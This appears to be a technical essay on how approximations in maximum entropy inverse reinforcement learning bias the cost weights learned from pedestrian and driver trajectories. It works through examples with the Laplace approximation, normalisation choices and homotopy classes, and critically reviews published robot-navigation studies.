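In another run, the pedestrian did what the model predicted, and the wheelchair kept to its plan. They passed an obstacle on opposite sides. In a separate trial, two people walked towards the wheelchair side by side, blocking a hallway. A planner that treated them as fixed obstacles would have found no way through. The joint model predicted that they would make room, and it rated passing on the right as most likely before either had begun to step aside. They did make room, and the wheelchair passed.

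To measure this advantage, Kretzschmar and colleagues recorded two pedestrians as they evaded a third person in a hallway. They replayed the two pedestrians in a simulation and let a planner control the third person. The rival planner used A\* to search over positions and times, and assumed that each pedestrian would keep walking at a constant velocity. Its result depended on the minimum distance that it had to plan for. The averages over ten scenarios were:

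| Planner | Smallest distance to a pedestrian | Average speed | Time steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| A\*, planned distance 0.2 m | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| A\*, planned distance 0.8 m | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

With the small planned distance, A\* came uncomfortably close to the pedestrians. With the large one, it often found no path and had to stop, which Trautman and Krause called the freezing robot problem in 2010. The joint model avoided both faults. (The speeds aren't quite comparable, because A\* had a limit of 0.5 m/s and the joint model's average was above it.)

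The 60 per cent figure exaggerates the difference, though. At that setting, A\* kept a slightly larger distance than the joint model, so a less cautious setting might have been a fairer match. Kuderer reports a similar simulation in which he varied the setting. He steered the wheelchair by hand past two pedestrians ten times, never coming closer than 0.3 metres, and then replayed the pedestrians' movements. Once A\* was cautious enough to keep 0.3 metres away in every run, it was blocked about 15 per cent of the time. The joint model kept the same distance and was never blocked.

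Replaying recorded pedestrians also favours a planner that predicts cooperation. The recorded people had already made room for someone, so predicting that they would was bound to be roughly right. If they had refused to move, a robot using the joint model might have driven too close to them while one using A\* stopped. Kuderer acknowledges that fixed recordings can't test the interaction, since real people react to the robot.

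He therefore repeated the comparison in a hallway with the real wheelchair and two pedestrians, with ten runs for each method from the same starting positions. The joint model was blocked for much less time than A\*, and for about as long as a human driver. It also accelerated less than A\*. This is better evidence because the pedestrians could respond, but it comes from one simple encounter. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether the learned weights are right, because the A\* planner has a more basic difference from the joint model in that it doesn't account for people stepping aside.

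## When does ignoring the spread around the best trajectory bias the weights?

Weighting several modes accounts for people who pass on different sides, but it still represents each side by one trajectory. The trajectories of people who pass on the left vary around the best one on that side, and Kretzschmar and colleagues say that replacing this spread with the mode underestimates the feature values in practice. If we consider a single homotopy class and assume that the demonstrations are random draws from the maximum entropy model, any error in the learned weights comes from ignoring the spread.

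### The gap between the average and the mode

Let x be the list of d free numbers that describe a trajectory, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the cost θᵀf(x) with respect to x, evaluated at the mode x\*. The eigenvalues of H measure how sharply the cost curves upwards in d perpendicular directions. The determinant det H is the product of these eigenvalues, so it is large when the mode lies at the bottom of a narrow valley and small when the valley is wide.

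The Laplace approximation treats the cost as quadratic around the mode, which turns the partition function into a Gaussian integral:

log Z(θ) ≈ −θᵀf(x\*) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H.

*Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix* (2026) gives the same formula for a problem in Bayesian statistics. The formula requires the cost to be smooth and H to be positive definite, which means the cost curves upwards in every direction.

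We can derive the bias from this formula, because the feature expectation E[fₖ] is minus the derivative of log Z with respect to θₖ. The first term contributes fₖ(x\*). (Changing θₖ also moves x\*, but at a minimum a small movement doesn't change the cost to first order.) The second term is constant. That leaves

E[fₖ] − fₖ(x\*) ≈ ½ d/dθₖ log det H.

The left-hand side is the error of the single-mode approximation for feature k. The right-hand side measures how much the valley narrows as θₖ, the weight on feature k, increases. Raising θₖ changes H by adding more of the feature's own curvature and by moving the mode to where the curvature may differ. The derivative has to include both effects.

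If every feature is quadratic in x, the curvature is the same everywhere and only the first effect remains. The gap is then exactly

½ tr(H⁻¹∇²fₖ).

Here ∇²fₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of feature k alone, H⁻¹ is the covariance matrix of the trajectories, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. So the gap is half the feature's curvature multiplied by the variance, summed over all directions. Squared acceleration curves upwards, so deviating from the best trajectory in either direction raises it on average, and its value at the best trajectory is lower than its average over all trajectories. Doubling all the weights halves the variance and therefore the gap.

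Near obstacles, the shift of the average path away from the mode can matter as much as the curvature of the features. Suppose a lamp post stands on a walker's direct line, and he passes it at a distance of y metres. The features are the detour y² and the closeness 1/y², both with weight 1. The cost y² + 1/y² is lowest at y = 1, where both features equal 1. Closeness curves upwards, so the quadratic formula would put its average at about 1.38. But the cost rises much faster towards the post than away from it, so the average distance is 1.17 metres, which lowers the average closeness. The two effects cancel, and the average closeness is exactly 1, the same as at the mode. Only the detour differs, with an average of 1.5.

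The mode would underestimate closeness if the direct line ran past the post on the walker's own side, and overestimate it if the line ran past on the far side. The remark by Kretzschmar and colleagues is therefore a good guide for acceleration but less reliable for clearance.

### Half a unit of cost per dimension

The total gap is easier to predict than its parts. With a quadratic cost, each of the d perpendicular directions adds ½ to the average excess cost of the samples, whatever its steepness. People sway further in a shallow direction, but each centimetre costs less. The total is

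θᵀ(E[f] − f(x\*)) = d/2.

The Laplace approximation gives the same total for costs that aren't quadratic. (Multiplying all the weights by t multiplies det H by tᵈ.)

With ten spline intervals, the trajectories of the two people in the corridor had 72 free numbers, so typical samples from the true model would have a cost about 36 higher than the best trajectory. With 20 intervals, there are 152 free numbers and the excess is 76. A typical sample therefore has a much higher cost than the most likely trajectory, even though each coordinate may be close.

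The extra dimensions affect acceleration more than velocity, because finer splines mainly add fast wiggles. Suppose squared velocity and squared acceleration both have weight 1. If someone sways from side to side with a period of ten seconds, acceleration accounts for 28 per cent of the extra cost. With a period of one second, it accounts for 98 per cent. Each added fast wiggle therefore raises the expected acceleration feature by almost ½ and barely changes the velocity feature. A loop that compares such samples with one smooth trajectory will lower the weight on acceleration too far.

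How steadily people move doesn't depend on how fine a spline the programmer chooses. If the recordings contain no fast wiggles, the single-mode loop learns about the same weights with a finer spline as with a coarser one. The full model learns a higher weight on acceleration, which suppresses wiggles that it would otherwise predict. In both cases, the difference between the two methods can grow with the number of control points, so a comparison between them should report that number.

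### The normalisation decides the bias

Minimising the excess cost J can recover only the ratios between the weights. As in the step-aside example, whether a gap in the features distorts these ratios depends on how we keep the weights from shrinking to zero.

Imagine a walker who chooses a sideways position x, in metres. The shortest line is at x = 0 and a shaded line is at x = 1. The features are f₁ = x² and f₂ = (x − 1)², and the true weights are (1, 3). The cost is

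x² + 3(x − 1)² = 4(x − 0.75)² + 0.75,

so the mode is 0.75. The second derivative of the cost is 8 and the variance is 1/8 = 0.125. At the mode, the features are (0.5625, 0.0625). Both curve upwards equally, so both averages are higher by the variance, which gives (0.6875, 0.1875).

No single position has these feature values. A walker with f₁ = 0.6875 would be at 0.83, where f₂ is only 0.03. So even with unlimited data, the single-mode update at the true weights is (−0.125, −0.125) instead of zero.

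For weights θ₁ and θ₂, the lowest-cost position is x\* = θ₂/(θ₁ + θ₂), and the average excess cost is

J(θ) = (θ₁ + θ₂)[(x\* − 0.75)² + 0.125].

If we fix the sum of the weights, J is lowest at x\* = 0.75, and we recover the true ratio θ₂/θ₁ = 3. If we fix the Euclidean length ‖θ‖, J is lowest at x\* ≈ 0.807, which gives a ratio of about 4.2. The spread adds 0.125(θ₁ + θ₂) to J, and when the length is fixed, making the weights more unequal lowers their sum and so reduces this term.

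Fixing a single weight has a larger effect. With θ₁ fixed, the loop stops only when f₂, the feature with the free weight, matches the data exactly. That happens at x\* ≈ 0.567, where the weight ratio is 1.3. With θ₂ fixed, f₁ has to match instead, and the ratio is 4.9. The table also gives results for true weights of (10, 30), which have the same ratio but a tenth of the variance.

| What is held fixed | Learned θ₂/θ₁, true weights (1, 3) | Learned θ₂/θ₁, true weights (10, 30) |
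|---|---|---|
| θ₁ + θ₂ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Length of θ | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| θ₁ | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| θ₂ | 4.9 | 3.1 |

Leaving out the normalisation doesn't avoid the choice. With small steps, Kuderer's loop shrinks these weights towards zero, and their ratio approaches 4.2 as they shrink. This happens because each step goes in the direction that lowers J fastest, and the part of the step that changes θ's direction lowers J at θ's current length. Stopping early gives a ratio between the initial one and 4.2.

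Fixing the sum doesn't always remove the bias either. In the lamp post example, it gives a ratio of 1.64 when the true ratio is 1. Fixing the weight on the detour instead recovers the true ratio in this example.

Both successful normalisations keep det H constant. In the first example H = 2(θ₁ + θ₂), and at the lamp post H = 8θ₁. This works because, by the bias formula, the gradient of J at the true weights is f̃ − f(x\*), which equals ½ times the gradient of log det H. If the normalisation fixes log det H, J has zero slope in every direction the normalisation allows, so the true ratio is a stationary point. With several recorded scenes, the normalisation has to fix the average of log det H over the scenes. This rule is a deduction from the Laplace approximation rather than a published theorem, and it is only as accurate as that approximation.

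A designer who fixes the length of θ or the sum of the weights for convenience is thus assuming something about how the spread depends on the weights. This assumption also depends on the units of the features, because measuring a feature in different units rescales its weight, which changes which weight vectors have the same length or sum.

### When the error is small

The second column of results in the table covers the more familiar case, in which the demonstrations are close to optimal. With a tenth of the variance, the error from fixing the length falls from 40 per cent to about 3 per cent. Fixing θ₁ still gives an error of 12 per cent, so no single threshold for "close" works in every case. Whether the demonstrations are close enough depends on how large their scatter is compared with how far the best trajectory moves when the ratio of the weights changes. Scatter of 10 centimetres is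 harmless if plausible weights give trajectories a metre apart, but serious if those trajectories are only 5 centimetres apart.

The error is also small, however much people's trajectories scatter, if the spread term hardly varies among the weights that the normalisation allows. This was the case when the sum of the weights was fixed. It would be unlikely with many features, such as jerk, clearance and speed, whose curvatures differ greatly.

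Someone who has learned weights from modes can check this condition by computing log det H in each scene for the learned weights and for a few alternatives with the same normalisation. If ½ log det H varies much less between them than J does, the spread can't have influenced the choice much. A spline trajectory with 72 free numbers has a 72 by 72 matrix, which is easy to handle. (For much larger problems, *Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix* is about obtaining log det H without building the matrix.)

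### Keeping the spread term

We can compute log det H, so we can also put it back into the objective. In the example with the shaded line, minimising J(θ) − ½ log det H gives the weights (1, 3) exactly, including their scale.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use a close relative of this objective. They apply the Laplace approximation at each demonstration instead of at the mode, so they never need to search for the best trajectory. Written with costs, the quantity that they minimise is, up to a constant,

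½ gᵀH⁻¹g − ½ log det H,

where g is the gradient of the cost at the demonstration and H is now the matrix of second derivatives there. For a quadratic cost, the first term equals the excess cost of the demonstration. It is small if the demonstration lies near the bottom of a valley, and the second term rewards weights that make the valley steep.

The computing time grows with the cube of the trajectory's length, or in proportion to it if the program linearises the dynamics. H may not be positive definite at the demonstration, in which case the logarithm may be undefined. Levine and Koltun therefore add a dummy feature that makes H positive definite, then gradually reduce its weight to zero.

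Levine and Koltun tested the method on a simulated robot arm with a known true reward, which had a peak surrounded by four pits and a penalty for large actions. The quality of the learned reward did not get appreciably worse as they added joints to the arm, which is encouraging for high-dimensional problems. These tests don't measure the bias discussed here, because Levine and Koltun scored the learned reward by how much true reward its best paths lost, and quite different weights can have nearly the same best paths. The demonstrations were also optimised paths, so there was no random spread for the spread term to account for. A direct test would draw demonstrations from a model with known weights, learn with and without the spread term, and compare the weights.

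Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, compared the method of Levine and Koltun with the single-mode approximation on recordings of real cars at roundabouts. Some cars drove freely and others had to merge in front of or behind another car. For each method, Wu and colleagues measured the average distance between the predicted and the real trajectories, and how probable the real trajectories were under the learned weights (a log-likelihood closer to zero is better):

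| | Free driving: distance | Free driving: log-likelihood | Merging: distance | Merging: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single mode | 0.29 m | −399 | 0.14 m | −802 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 m | −662 | 0.14 m | −595 |

Keeping the spread term helped with distances in free driving and with probabilities in merging, but made probabilities in free driving much worse. Its effect on individual features was just as mixed. For acceleration along the road, it raised the relative error from 0.19 to 0.48 in free driving and lowered it from 0.69 to 0.42 in merging.

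The two methods differ in more than the spread term, so these results don't show that the spread is unimportant. Evaluating H at a noisy recording is riskier than evaluating it at a smooth optimised trajectory. Wu and colleagues found that training with the Laplace approximation was sensitive to noise and to the choice of features, and that computing H sometimes failed numerically. A cleaner comparison would be between the single-mode objective and the same objective with ½ log det H, evaluated at the mode, added to it. Even that would measure only how well each version predicts, because the drivers' true weights are unknown.

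### Noise, habits and missing features

So far the demonstrations have come from the maximum entropy model itself. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, list three reasons why observed decisions may not be optimal: measurement errors, people deviating from their own best decision, and a model with the wrong form. These affect the weights differently, and restoring the spread term accounts only for random deviations of the kind the model describes.

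Measurement errors add scatter unrelated to preferences. If a sensor doubled the variance in the shaded-line example, the full maximum entropy model would learn weights of (0.5, 1.5) instead of (1, 3). The ratio stays the same here because both features have the same curvature, but on real trajectories it usually changes. For example, if a tracker's estimate sways sideways by one centimetre once a second, the error adds about 0.78 to the acceleration feature of a ten-second walk and only 0.02 to the velocity feature. Smoothing the recordings removes this error, but also removes any real swaying at the same frequency.

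Aswani and colleagues prove that two existing methods learn the wrong parameters from noisy decisions, even with unlimited data. Both methods minimise a measure of how far the observed decisions are from being optimal. Aswani and colleagues explain that the noise displaces the decision, whereas the methods measure the change in cost. This explanation also applies to J, although J is not identical to either measure.

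They propose choosing the parameters whose optimal decisions are closest to the observed ones in squared distance. In the shaded-line example, this gives x\* = 0.75 and a ratio of 3 under every normalisation in the table, because rescaling θ doesn't change x\*. The method's use for trajectories is limited because the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for the general case is unlikely to exist, and because the guarantee of finding the true parameters assumes that the noise averages to zero around the optimal decision. That assumption fails at the lamp post, where the best distance is 1 metre but walkers average 1.17. Fitting distances there would give a ratio of 1.85 instead of 1, which is worse than the 1.64 from minimising the excess cost with the sum fixed.

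Systematic deviations are harder to deal with. Suppose the walkers average 0.85 instead of 0.75. They may do this out of habit, even though 0.75 would be better by their own standards, or to avoid a puddle near x = 0 that none of the features describes. In both cases, the maximum entropy model learns a ratio of 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7, with or without an approximation, and more recordings of the same scene won't correct it.

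*Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) partly separates these causes with a method that estimates the amount of suboptimality and the parameters together from noisy measurements. It proves that the estimates converge to the true values in its setting. But the method assumes the form of the cost function is known, so it can't be relied on to detect a missing feature. Recording the same people on a dry day would reveal the puddle, but a habit that appears in every scene is much harder to tell from a preference.

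Variation in excess cost between demonstrations can also reveal a problem. The average can't, because fitting the scale of the maximum entropy weights makes it about d/2 in any case. With a quadratic cost and d = 72 free numbers, the excess costs should have a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 6. If they range from 10 to 90, the walkers probably have different preferences or the features leave something out.

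### Lessons from structured prediction

People who train programs to label sentences or images face a related problem because they often can't compute the best labelling exactly. In *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, Kulesza and Pereira show that learning can fail even when the approximation's quality is guaranteed.

In one of their examples, a program labels three connected points, and each pair of points has one label in common. The task is to give the pair with the largest input its common label. Equal weights solve this if the program finds the highest-scoring labelling exactly. A common approximation lets each point be half one label and half another. Its score is at most 1.5 times the true maximum here, but it returns the half-and-half labelling for any weights that could produce the right answers, so no weights solve the task with this approximation.

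In another example, the weights (1, −1) would work, but the learning rule moves the weights away from them. The approximation gives one group of points about 9 per cent too much influence. The program mislabels both training examples on every pass, and the two corrections nearly cancel, leaving a net change of (−0.05, 0.05) each time.

Kulesza and Pereira's approximations may fail to find the best labelling, whereas the single-mode loop is biased even if it always finds the best trajectory. In that case, small steps approach a minimum of J, so the loop avoids the runaway behaviour of their second example, but the true weights may not be at that minimum. Kulesza and Pereira similarly prove that the half-and-half approximation is safe with the structured perceptron if some weights make the approximation give every right answer by a margin. This approximation finds an exact maximum, though over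 a larger set of labellings.

Biased weights can be useful. In *Estimating the "Wrong" Graphical Model*, Wainwright (2006) proves that when a program uses the same approximation to learn a model and to make predictions with it, learning the wrong parameters can be beneficial, because the errors in learning partly compensate for the errors in prediction.

The lamp post gives a small example of this. A robot that follows the lowest-cost trajectory under the true weights passes the post at 1 metre, but people average 1.17 metres. With the biased ratio of 1.64, the robot passes at 1.13 metres, closer to the human average. In the shaded-line example, the bias does harm. People average 0.75, and the true weights would put the robot there too, but fixing the length of θ moves it to 0.81.

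Wainwright's proof doesn't cover the single-mode approximation. The logarithm of the partition function is the maximum, over all distributions of trajectories, of entropy minus average cost. Wainwright replaces the entropy with an approximation that still rewards spreading the probability out, and his analysis relies on that property. Using only the best trajectory drops the entropy. The errors also may not cancel when a robot uses the learned weights to predict the probabilities of a pedestrian's possible movements, rather than to choose one trajectory to follow, because that prediction includes the spread.

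## When do errors about the classes bias the weights?

Scatter around a single best trajectory can bias the learned weights even when all walkers pass on the same side. When walkers also choose between sides, the learning program must determine which homotopy classes were available, how probable each one is, and which one each demonstration belongs to. An error in any of these changes the features that the program compares with those of the demonstrations, and the program adjusts the weights to compensate.

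### Every split becomes a tie

Suppose 70 of 100 pairs of walkers pass each other on the left and 30 on the right, and every pair follows the best trajectory for its side. Let g be the cost of the best right pass minus the cost of the best left pass. If the two classes are equally wide, the maximum entropy model gives a right pass a probability of e^(−g)/(1 + e^(−g)), which is 30 per cent when g = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

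The single-mode loop can't recover this gap, because it minimises the average excess cost J. When g is positive, the pairs on the left have no excess cost and each pair on the right has an excess of g, so J = 0.3g. When g is negative, J = 0.7|g|. J is therefore smallest at g = 0, where both sides cost the same.

A 99:1 split leads to the same answer. J is then 0.01g for positive gaps and 0.99|g| for negative ones, so the minimum is still a tie. If all 100 pairs go left, every positive gap fits equally well. One pair on the right is enough to rule out all of these gaps in favour of a tie. (The tie is fragile in this case. A slope of 0.01 is so small that scatter within the classes can easily pull the weights away from it.)

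The tie also distorts the ratio between the weights. In the earlier example, the best left pass had features of 6 for acceleration and 4 for closeness, and the best right pass had 8 and 3, so the gap is g = 2θ₁ − θ₂. If both true weights are 0.85, the gap is 0.85 and 30 per cent go right. A tie requires θ₂ = 2θ₁, so the loop gives closeness twice the weight of acceleration, although the true weights are equal. The multi-mode approximation recovers the correct gap here because its weights wₖ can reproduce any split.

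### Wide and narrow classes

That success depends on the classes being equally wide. A class's width is the integral of exp(−excess cost) over the class, where a trajectory's excess cost is its cost minus the cost of the best trajectory in that class. The probability of a class is proportional to its width times exp(−cost of its best trajectory).

If the right-hand class is three times as wide as the left, 30 per cent of walkers go right when 3e^(−g) = 3/7, which gives g = ln 7 ≈ 1.95. The multi-mode approximation leaves out the factor of three and still gives 0.85, less than half the true gap. If the left-hand class is three times as wide instead, the true gap is ln(7/9) ≈ −0.25. The best right pass has a slightly lower cost, and most people go left only because there are more good ways to go left. The approximation still gives 0.85, which has the wrong sign.

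One class can easily be three times as wide as another, because the width is a product over directions. With 72 free numbers, this takes only 1.5 per cent more spread in each direction, and 10 per cent more would make the class over 900 times as wide. Real differences are probably concentrated in a few directions. An obstacle hardly affects the cost of fast wiggles, so their contribution to the width is much the same on both sides of the obstacle and cancels in the ratio. A finer spline mainly adds such wiggles, so it shouldn't change the ratio much.

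Whether people choose as if width counted is a question about human behavior rather than approximation. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue that width should count for less. Their model, LESS, divides the probability density of each trajectory by a measure of how many other trajectories have similar features, so a cluster of near-duplicates counts roughly as a single option.

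Bobu and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which people chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group had two equally short routes, one on each side, and 47.5 per cent went left. Another group had two extra routes on the right, as short as the others, and 41 per cent went left. For this second group, the maximum entropy model, which Bobu and colleagues call the Boltzmann model, counts each of the three right-hand routes and predicts that 23 per cent will go left, while LESS predicts 47.5 per cent.

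So the extra routes multiplied the odds of going right by about 1.3, rather than by the three that the Boltzmann model predicts. But the groups were small, with 37 people who saw the extra routes and 40 who didn't. Bobu and colleagues' statistical test rejects the Boltzmann prediction, but it treats the 47.5 per cent from the group without the extra routes as exact. Allowing for chance in both groups gives a 95 per cent interval for the factor from about 0.5 to 3.3, which includes both one (no effect) and three (the Boltzmann prediction).

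If walkers choose as LESS assumes, the multi-mode gap of 0.85 is about right and ln 7 is too large. But LESS measures similarity by features. If route length were the only feature, all four routes would count as duplicates and each would get a quarter of the probability, as in the Boltzmann model. LESS can distinguish the sides only if the features include something that differs between them, such as the winding angle.

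### Spread that looks like choice

The multi-mode approximation can be badly wrong even when the classes are equally wide. Suppose a single feature f has true weight θ = 10. In class one f = 1 + ‖z‖², and in class two f = 2 + ‖z‖², where z is a vector of six free parameters describing how a trajectory deviates from the best one in its class.

The best trajectory in class two has a cost 10 higher than the best in class one, so only about 1 walker in 22,000 chooses class two, and nearly all the demonstrations are in class one. Each free number has a variance of 1/(2θ) = 0.05, and together these variances add 0.3 to the average feature, which is therefore 1.3 in the demonstrations.

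The point masses have features of exactly 1 and 2. They can average 1.3 only if class two gets 30 per cent of the probability, which requires θ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The learned weight is less than a tenth of the true one, and the model now expects nearly a third of walkers to do something that almost nobody does. More free numbers make the error worse:

| Free numbers | Average feature | Learned θ (true value 10) | Predicted share of class two |
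|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.20 | 10% |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 30% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.41 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% |

With more than ten free numbers, a match would require a negative weight, for which no best trajectory exists. With 72 free numbers, the average would be 4.6, which is higher than the value at either mode.

If the modes have lower feature values than real walkers' trajectories, the model can make up the difference by moving probability to classes with higher values. This may explain the preference for highly unlikely classes that Kretzschmar and colleagues attribute to underestimated feature values. An incomplete list of classes or a poor optimiser could also produce this preference.

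One way to tell these causes apart is to replace each demonstration with the best trajectory in its class and learn again. In the example, the average feature drops to 1.00005, and matching it gives θ = 10. If the preference for improbable classes remained after this replacement in real data, the spread wouldn't be the cause. The replacement is better for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it, because it discards all the demonstrations' information about behaviour within a class. With only 100 demonstrations, probably none would be in class two, and θ would grow without limit.

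### When a class is missing

If the program finds only the left class in the 70:30 example, the weights become biased. The demonstrations average 6.6 for acceleration and 3.7 for closeness, compared with 6 and 4 for the best left pass, so every update lowers the weight on acceleration and raises the weight on closeness. With no right pass on the list to reverse them, the updates stop only if the best left pass changes until its features match the average of both groups. The weights then describe people who swerve widely to the left, which nobody in the demonstrations did.

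A negative excess cost is a warning sign here, as it is when an optimiser is stuck on the wrong side. The reported value is 0.6θ₁ − 0.3θ₂, which is negative when θ₂ exceeds 2θ₁.

It also helps to check which classes were possible at each moment of a recording. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) does this to test whether trajectory predictors overlook a class. For two road users whose paths are about to cross, it keeps their recorded paths but speeds one up and slows the other down, within the limits of comfortable driving, and then does the reverse. If only one of these versions avoids a collision, only one order of passing is left. The paper calls the point where this happens the inevitable homotopy state.

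A demonstration that starts after this point contains no information about the choice between the two orders. If a program still lists the other order as an alternative the driver rejected, it will overstate the driver's preference. The method only varies speeds, so it can't show whether two people walking straight at each other could have passed on the other side.

### Penalising paths on the wrong side

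*PRTIRL Based Socially Adaptive Path Planning for Mobile Robots* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2022) deals with planned paths that belong to a different class from the demonstration. In one example, two pedestrians walk towards each other. The demonstrator steers the robot around them, while the planner takes a shorter path that blocks one of them.

They modify an earlier method called RTIRL. In *Learning Human-Aware Path Planning with Fully Convolutional Networks*, Pérez-Higueras, Caballero and Merino describe RTIRL as maximum entropy learning built around RRT\*, a planner that grows a tree of paths through random points and keeps improving them. The cost has five features: distance to the goal, distance to the nearest obstacle, and three that measure closeness to a person's front, back and side.

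In each scene, the learning loop runs RRT\* several times with the current weights and uses the average features of the resulting paths in place of E[f]. The paths vary because the planner picks random points, not because they are sampled from the maximum entropy model. Given enough time, every run would find the lowest-cost path, and the average would become the single-mode approximation. Like that approximation, this method cannot recover the scale of the weights. When the runs are short, the share of paths on each side also depends on how easily the planner finds a path there by random sampling.

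Ding and colleagues add a penalty to the features of a planned path if it passes a pedestrian on a different side from the demonstration. If the demonstrated path has length L_D and the planned path has length L, the penalty is

c · √(L_D/L − 1)

when the planned path is shorter, and zero otherwise. The constant c sets its strength. For a demonstration of 12 metres, a planned path of 10 metres gets a penalty of 0.45c and one of 11.9 metres gets 0.09c. A path of 12 metres or more gets none, even if it goes between two people who are talking. Ding and colleagues argue that paths in the wrong class are usually shorter, because the pull of the goal has outweighed the social features, and that the ordinary features are enough to correct the longer ones.

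The penalty makes the planned path's features larger, so the update raises the weights. The published formula adds a single number to a list of features without specifying how to divide it among them, although the division determines which weights increase. The update is also no longer a subgradient of the excess cost. Even at the true weights, it would keep changing them whenever the planned path ended up on the other side.

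To compare two paths, Ding and colleagues pair up points along them and draw a line between the points in each pair. If any line comes within a set distance of a pedestrian, they treat the paths as belonging to different classes. This test ignores walls and other obstacles. It can also separate two paths that pass a pedestrian on the same side if one of them passes too close, because the ends of the lines lie on the paths.

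They tested the method in simulation. Volunteers steered a robotic wheelchair by remote control through 25 scenes, each 12 by 12 metres, which gave one demonstration per scene. In each of three experiments, Ding and colleagues trained on 15 scenes and tested on the other ten:

| | Same class as the demonstration: RTIRL | Same class: with penalty | Area between the paths: RTIRL | Area: with penalty |
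|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 77.5% | 90% | 0.0156 | 0.0135 |
| Experiment 2 | 60% | 87.5% | 0.0153 | 0.0143 |
| Experiment 3 | 80% | 95% | 0.0123 | 0.0097 |

The share of paths in the demonstrator's class rose from 72.5 to 90.8 per cent on average, but training targets exactly this measure. The area between the planned and the demonstrated path, a more independent measure, fell by only 13 per cent, and the differences in each experiment were about the size of the standard errors. The three test sets also overlap, since 25 scenes can't supply 30 different ones.

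According to Ding and colleagues, RTIRL put too much weight on distance to the goal, and its weights for pedestrians didn't converge correctly. This is consistent with dissimilar paths having distorted the weights. But the volunteers' true weights are unknown, so the experiment can't show that the new weights are closer to them.

Thirty participants from one engineering school also rated paths in nine scenes by how well the paths matched their own behaviour. Paths planned with the penalty averaged 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for RTIRL. In a separate test, participants mistook 70.8 per cent of the planned paths for human demonstrations. Ding and colleagues don't report how often participants recognised a real demonstration as human, so it is hard to judge how good this result is.

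A penalty assumes that the demonstrator's side was the only acceptable one, but a single demonstration can't establish this. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues trained a neural network to draw paths to a goal, using one example path per scene. In some scenes where passing on either side was about equally good, the network unexpectedly drew both paths. If the planner picks the other side in such a scene, its choice doesn't need correcting.

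### Staying in the demonstrator's class

We can keep the optimiser from entering the wrong class instead of penalising that class. Kuderer's check after every step does this, as do the constraints that de Groot and colleagues add to their planner. The demonstrated class can't be missing, because the demonstration belongs to it, and class widths don't matter, because the program never compares classes.

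However, any feature that is the same for every trajectory in a class, such as whether someone walks between two friends, cancels out of the comparison, so its weight stays at its initial value. The spread also remains a problem. In the example with six free numbers, the demonstrations in class one average 1.3 and the best trajectory has a feature value of 1, so the weight shrinks to zero. With the multi-mode approximation, the weight at least stopped at 0.85, though for the wrong reason.

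*Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) combines this remedy with two others. It splits recordings of drivers by their discrete decision, so each group contains trajectories from a single homotopy class. Within each group, it learns the cost with Levine and Koltun's method, which keeps a term for the spread. It then learns the discrete decision separately, again assuming that lower costs make a decision exponentially more likely. Modelling each decision separately avoids fitting one set of weights to both hurried and relaxed drivers, but it leaves fewer demonstrations for each set. If 5 of 100 drivers merge in front of another car, the weights for that decision are learned from only those five drivers.

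### Correcting for width and spread

If we want the choice of class to inform the cost weights, we can keep all the modes and correct them. The Laplace approximation gives the width of class k as a constant divided by √det Hₖ, where Hₖ is the matrix H at that class's mode. The corrected weights are therefore

wₖ ∝ exp(−cₖ) / √det Hₖ.

This fixes the case with one class three times as wide as the other, but does nothing for the confusion of spread with choice. Both classes have the same width there, so the corrected weights are the same as before and θ still comes out at 0.85. The features need a correction too:

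E[f] ≈ Σₖ wₖ [f(x\*ₖ) + ½ ∇ log det Hₖ],

where the gradient is taken with respect to θ. In the example, the extra term is 3/θ. At θ = 10 it adds 0.3, which accounts for the whole excess, and class two goes back to being improbable. Both corrections follow from using the Laplace approximation for the partition function of each class and adding up the results.

The corrections require a matrix of second derivatives for every class in every scene. They also assume that the cost has a single, roughly quadratic valley in each class. In the doorway example, either person could wait for the other within the same class, so there are two valleys and the formula would count only one. For costs that aren't quadratic, the corrected objective may not be convex, so the search could get stuck at a local optimum. If people behave more like LESS than like the maximum entropy model, the width correction makes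 the inferred preferences worse, though the correction for spread within a class may still be needed.

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) also builds its comparison set from optimised trajectories rather than random ones. It can adjust how much each observation counts in the partition function, and it chooses its step sizes to keep the learned features close to the demonstrated ones. A small set of optimised trajectories shows what people could have done but not how many similar trajectories surround each one, so the method has to account for that number in how it weights the trajectories.

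### Learning the choice separately

The mixture model has separate weights for the choice of class. In the example with six free numbers, these weights would make the model's probability of class two match its observed share, which is close to zero, however widely people scatter within class one. But θ still shrinks to zero, as before, if the program represents each class by its mode, so the remedy works only with a better estimate of the average features within a class.

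*SHINE* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) replaces the class weights with a neural network. The network uses everyone's recent movements to estimate how much each candidate path's class differs from the one a person would choose. The difference is graded, so a path that passes one of ten pedestrians differently from the recorded person counts as 0.1. The robot takes the path with the smallest estimated difference, and a separate planner works out the path's details.

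In each of five tests, the network learned from recordings of pedestrians in four places and then predicted choices in a fifth. It predicted the person's actual class 95.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 77.2 per cent for choosing the shortest path and 60.5 per cent for choosing the smoothest.

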